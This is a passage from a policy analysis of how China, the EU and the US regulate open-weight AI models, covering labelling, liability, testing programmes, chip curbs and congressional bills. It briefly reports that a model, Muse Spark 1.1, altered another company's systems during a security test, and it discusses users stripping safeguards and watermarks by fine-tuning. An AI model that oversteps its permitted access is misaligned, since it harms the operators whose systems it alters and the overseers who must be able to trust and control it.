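China's Interim Measures for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but only when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and development that doesn't involve such a service. The rules therefore cover Z.ai's public chatbot but apparently not the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. A Chinese company that builds a public app on those weights has to comply even if it did not train the model. If the app could influence public opinion, the company must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

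Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures focus on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights. They put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour, so a model could satisfy rules on political content and still help someone break into a computer network.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. These recommendations are not binding by themselves, but TC260's documents can influence what companies do to get their services approved. In February 2024, for example, it told providers of services to the public that any outside foundation model they used should already be registered with the authorities.

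### Who can act after release

A Partnership on AI study by Srikumar and colleagues lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm from open models, and no single party can carry out all of them.

| Party | What it can still do after release | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Publish warnings and corrected versions, and report incidents it learns of | It cannot change or withdraw other people's copies |
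| Modifier | Test the changed model and document new data | It may be anonymous, and most modifications fall below the EU's threshold |
| Hosting platform | Remove files, require documentation and, if it runs the model, monitor use | Files can move to another site or a private computer |
| Company deploying the model | Filter requests, watch for misuse and handle complaints | It may not know what the developer tested |
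| User | Avoid harmful uses and check the output | A criminal will ignore the duty |

The AI Act gives the original developer most of the pre-release duties and gives product duties to the companies that sell or use AI systems. This broadly fits the principle that duties follow control. The arrangement is weakest for hosting platforms, which have few duties under the AI Act as hosts, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to deal with reports of illegal content. Lawmakers could reasonably expect more from hosts that also run models for customers than from sites that only store files.

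The Partnership on AI's study also distinguishes reckless use from deliberate misuse. Product-safety rules can influence a company that carelessly weakens a safeguard, because the company can be identified and has customers and money to lose. They do little to stop someone who downloads a model to commit a crime. For deliberate misuse, Srikumar and colleagues recommend public-safety measures, such as biological-weapons precautions that work regardless of which model the attacker uses.

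Licences cannot fill the gap. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### The limits of labels

The EU's transparency rules show how a duty can fail to cover open models even when the law doesn't exempt them. Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply generative AI systems have had to put machine-readable marks on their output, though systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Professional users must also label deepfakes. The AI Act generally exempts open-source AI systems, but not from these transparency duties, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* confirms.

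The marking duty falls on the supplier of a finished system, not on the developer of the model inside it. This works for a commercial image app, whose maker can mark every picture, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave out the marking software. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of professional users, including the duty to label deepfakes.

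One possible remedy is to build the watermark into the model's weights. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the labelling code suggested this for open models. But users can remove such a watermark by fine-tuning the model, as they could with earlier ones.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also require platforms where people post content to look for hidden marks and warn readers when they find signs that a post came from AI. These checks can catch material that a careless user failed to label, but detection is much harder once someone has removed the mark. Readers who come to expect labels may also trust an unlabelled fake more.

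### Liability for harm

Most of these laws allow regulators to fine companies but don't compensate victims. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It is less clear whether this exclusion covers a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service.

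Suppose the Dutch company adapts its chatbot to give medical advice, and a wrong dose injures a patient. The patient can bring a claim against the company even if the error came from the open model, because the company sold the finished product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer. These rules give companies a reason to test open models before using them.

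Deliberate crime is harder to deal with. If a fraudster uses an open model to clone someone's voice, the fraudster is liable, but the victim may never identify them. The victim could try suing the developer for negligence. A court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the fraud, whether it took reasonable care, and whether its release caused the loss. Causation is especially difficult to decide if the fraudster could have used another model.

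Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A developer's own tests could weaken the second argument. For example, a company that had fine-tuned its model for fraud to test it before publication would find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected its use for fraud.

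## United States federal policy since 2023

Congress has passed no general law on open models, so federal policy consists mostly of presidential orders, agency reports and export rules. The Biden and Trump administrations have both declined to restrict open weights. In 2024, Biden officials said they had too little evidence to justify restrictions. In 2026, Trump officials reportedly left open models out of a new testing programme, while also trying to keep advanced American chips from Chinese developers.

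### The inquiry of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were very good, or could easily be modified to become very good, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

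The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ran the inquiry. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. Its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), relied largely on this feedback. NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open models by comparing them with closed models, smaller models and other existing technology, and weighed three policies.

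| Policy | Main arguments for | Main arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the publication of weights | Attackers and rival countries would find it harder to use advanced models | Safety research would suffer, investment might move abroad, and other countries could still publish |
| Monitor the risks and prepare to act | The public keeps the benefits while officials gain staff and knowledge | It costs money, burdens small companies and could expose trade secrets |
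| Accept or promote openness | Developers face the least regulation, and small firms and academics gain access | The government would understand the risks less well and have fewer ways to reduce them |

NTIA chose monitoring because the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out future ones. It added that a ban would prevent researchers and regulators from learning more about the technology. This is the exception to the economists' case for waiting, because delaying release has less value if some of the information comes only from release.

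The weakness of this policy is that proof of a serious risk might appear only after someone has released a dangerous model. NTIA acknowledged this, and also that restrictions work best before any open model has the relevant ability. It therefore wanted officials to treat closed models as an early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.

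AISI has since put that time at four to seven months for hacking. This is very short for a government. One bill now before Congress would give officials 180 days just to write the first set of rules.

NTIA also illustrated how officials might set thresholds in advance. For weapons, they would assess how much training a person needs to build one with a model's help, and how tightly the law controls the materials. If building the weapon takes a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, they would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build it with unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, they would consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If an average person could build it even with heavily regulated materials, the only option in NTIA's grid would be to restrict the models.

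To use such a grid, officials need to test models early and well. NTIA warned that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this, and it still has little. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had stopped publishing its research, though it released its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. Two former officials said the White House had recently become involved in supervising its staff. Critics fear that politics could now influence the centre's findings, while others think it may gain prominence and funding.

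### The Action Plan of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which moved policy from monitoring open models towards promoting them. The White House argued that start-ups, academics and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to a closed model's developer need open models. It also argued that open models could become global standards, so the country needed "leading open models founded on American values".

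The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights. It recommended making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to access. It also gave NTIA, which had considered restrictions a year earlier, the job of helping smaller businesses adopt open models.

The plan kept part of the earlier policy by directing CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks and to study Chinese models. But it set no threshold at which a developer should withhold weights. NTIA had recommended both supporting open models, including with subsidies, and preparing to restrict them.

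Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) extended the geopolitical argument in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They wrote that the models people build on will become the infrastructure of the world's AI systems. This is a reason to want American open models to succeed, but it is little help in judging how dangerous any of them may be.

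### Distillation and the curbs on Chinese developers

By the spring of 2026, Congress was considering penalties for Chinese companies accused of copying American models. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly distil American models, and consider sanctions against them (*US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, The Straits Times).

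The release of Kimi K3 in July made the matter more urgent. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of improperly distilling American models and illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips. Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

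ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials considered several measures short of a ban, including limits on government purchases and public security warnings. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have stopped Americans from using the laboratories' technology without a licence. The prospect of such curbs prompted the industry's open letter in defence of open weights. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by mid-October the government had not added any of the developers to the list over distillation.

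The accusation of distillation concerns property more than safety. If Moonshot copied part of Claude's ability, Anthropic has a grievance, but a hacker gets the same help from Kimi K3 whether Moonshot copied that ability or developed it. Distillation still matters for safety because it can shorten the time before an open model matches a closed one.

In November the government restricted China's remote access to computing power instead. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use more computing power than roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. This limit is low compared with what a leading developer uses, as Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. Some data centres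 that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, because developers use other models' outputs in the later stages of training. Limits on chips, he said, hinder the large initial training runs behind each new generation. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing. The effect will vary, because Z.ai and DeepSeek are also building systems on Huawei's chips.

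Unlike rules about published weights, limits on computing take effect before the weights exist, so they could give defenders more time. But they apply equally to careful and careless Chinese developers, and they do nothing about dangerous open models trained in the United States.

### The testing programme and its exemption

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Developers would submit a model 30 days before its full release so that officials could assess its "advanced cyber capabilities" (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The order followed Anthropic's warning in April about the hacking ability of Mythos.

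White House officials discussed the details with leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish them. People familiar with the plan told several news organisations that it exempted open models, though the accounts differed on which ones.

- American open models are exempt, wrote Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The article, from *The Wall Street Journal*, also said that only closed American models with leading hacking abilities were covered.
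- Chinese open models are exempt, according to a Bloomberg article, The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.
- Open models in general are exempt, reported Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

These accounts are compatible, since a programme that covered only closed American models would exclude every open model, wherever its developer was based. However, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that an exempt open model might still face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

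The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot confirm what it exempts or tell whether officials have changed it.

Although the programme is voluntary, the exemption spares developers of open models real pressure to delay releases. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later, and OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. The government had also shown in June that it was prepared to act against a model, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

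### Should open models be exempt?

NTIA's idea of an early warning provides a good argument for the exemption. If closed models gain each dangerous ability first, the government will learn from testing them what open models will be able to do some months later. Testing the open models as well would then add little. The government can also test a Chinese model once its weights are public, without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

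A review that covered only American open models could also handicap them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it first offered the model. An American competitor that waited 30 days for a review would lose time to a Chinese company outside the review. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, objected to regulation more broadly, telling a conference in August that any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials completed it.

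The early-warning argument depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days after the White House meeting, and in Anthropic's later test it wrote complete exploits nearly as often as Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose abilities had prompted the testing programme. Officials could tell from tests of Mythos that an open model with similar abilities would come, but not when it would arrive or how easily users could remove its safeguards.

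MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects that the exemption treats similar models differently for a reason unrelated to how dangerous they are. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a security test, and in August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy argues that Meta's different business decision does not justify exempting 1.2 from the same tests.

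Supporters of the exemption reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy answers that closed models can also lose their safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. This answer is fairly weak, since a closed model's developer can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account, and a distilled copy is a different model. A better reply is that testers should remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

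The exemption makes little difference for most open models, because they are not capable enough for the programme to cover them. It matters only for open models with leading hacking abilities, for which an early test is most valuable. Officials who discover a problem in a closed model after its release can still ask the developer to restrict it, but the 30 days before publication may be their only chance to act on a problem in an open model.

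### Whether a ban could work

Testing models has limited effect if the government cannot stop the release of those that fail. MacCarthy therefore wants a ban on models that fail, and argues that officials could enforce it through the companies that supply models or the servers to run them. Most users download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or rent servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. NTIA had also suggested that the government could order platforms not to carry restricted weights.

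The technology reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would fail because published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so it would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers but not criminals abroad, who would download the files anyway. NTIA notes that developers can release models without a platform, as Mistral did with one of its models through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

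Downloading GLM-5.3, one of the largest models at 756 gigabytes, takes about an hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second. This delay hardly helps a regulator, because each complete copy can be used to make others.

MacCarthy accepts that some people would violate a ban, as they violate gun and copyright laws, but argues that it would still make dangerous models hard to find and unattractive to ordinary users. The sexual image variants that survived removal from the main sites support both sides, because people could still get them but had to know where to look.

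Legal orders also have more effect on large models, which NTIA noted are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres. A cloud company can easily stop offering a banned model as a service, but to stop customers from running it on rented processors, it would have to inspect their work. That would reduce the privacy that attracts hospitals and banks to open models. As smaller models become more capable, fewer users will need a data centre.

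A ban would therefore work best against casual misuse of very large models, and worst against foreign governments and organised criminals. It would be far more effective if officials imposed it before publication, because an American developer can keep weights it has not yet released. If a model has already been published abroad, the government can only make access harder at home.

MacCarthy considers foreign jurisdictions the main obstacle and wants the US to negotiate with China, which already cooperates with the US against child abuse networks and cyber scams. He argues that exempting open models from safety reviews gives up leverage, because the US could otherwise make passing them a condition of access to its market. The US has this leverage over companies like Moonshot and Z.ai, which sell services as well as publish weights, but has less over a developer that earns nothing from American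 users.

### Three proposals in Congress and outside it

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Developer | Finances over the previous three years | Main duties added at this level |
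|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

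The bill treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so it covers published weights. If a developer hosts a model and later releases its weights, the release can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new report. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Such an order could prevent a release, but it could not retrieve copies that had already been downloaded.

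The bill also partly settles the argument over baselines. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not an earlier open model, to show that its model added little. This prevents successive releases from steadily raising the baseline, at least for information. The definition does not settle how to treat a model that carries out attacks itself.

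Like California's law, the bill sets a computing threshold that would probably miss an open model such as GLM-5.3, despite the model's hacking ability. The official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to amend the law if developers learned to produce dangerous abilities with less computing.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to the use of American open models and help remove them, according to its sponsor's office (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as data theft, censorship and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American models.

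*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the complaint has some merit on weapons. An American open model that provided instructions for making a pathogen would be as dangerous as a Chinese one. Concerns about censorship or a foreign government's access to data are better reasons for examining Chinese models separately.

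The Manhattan Institute has proposed a bargain that would protect leading American laboratories from competition law in return for regular open releases of models that pass an independent evaluation. The models would need to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so advanced that rivals could use them to copy the laboratories' best work. The institute believes that such models exist but concedes that the range of suitable models may be narrow. That range might disappear if Chinese developers publish models that an American evaluator would reject as too dangerous.

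### After the November elections

None of the three proposals is law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only less strict state laws, require more incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

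The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, the last reported vote on the bill. It has a Republican sponsor and will need Democratic support in the new House. The Manhattan Institute's bargain is still only a think tank's proposal, although the laboratories have asked Congress for the legal protection it would offer.

The Democrats will have large majorities in both chambers, but neither will be big enough to override a presidential veto. Their 56 Senate seats also fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a determined minority. Limits on chips have a better chance in the short term, because the leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them.

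### Safety and rivalry

One way to separate safety motives from rivalry with China is to ask whether the government would make the same choice if the developer came from a different country. NTIA's thresholds would apply equally to any model that helped someone make a weapon, and the FRONTIER Act's duties depend on computing and money, so both follow mainly from safety principles. Rivalry with China better explains the chip rule, which depends on where a company has its headquarters, and the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which defines the models it supports by nationality.

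Policy towards China has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Six months later, the department restricted Chinese companies' use of similar technology in other countries.

The testing exemption passes the nationality test if it covers all open models, but it does not follow from a safety principle. It conflicts with the principles of testing open and closed models alike and taking more care over irreversible steps. The public value of openness is a reason not to ban open models, but a 30-day review is a much smaller burden than a ban. The best remaining explanation is that officials wanted to help American open models compete and feared that reviews would slow them down.

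Competition with China can also increase the danger that safety policy is meant to reduce. The first group of recommendations in the House Homeland Security Committee's November report was about building an American alternative, an idea that Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, praised as more useful than simply obstructing China. But American open models must be at least nearly as capable as Chinese ones to win customers, and anyone can download them, including the attackers officials worry about. The Manhattan Institute would therefore require an independent evaluation before each release. Under the exemption as reported, the government would promote such models without first asking to test them.
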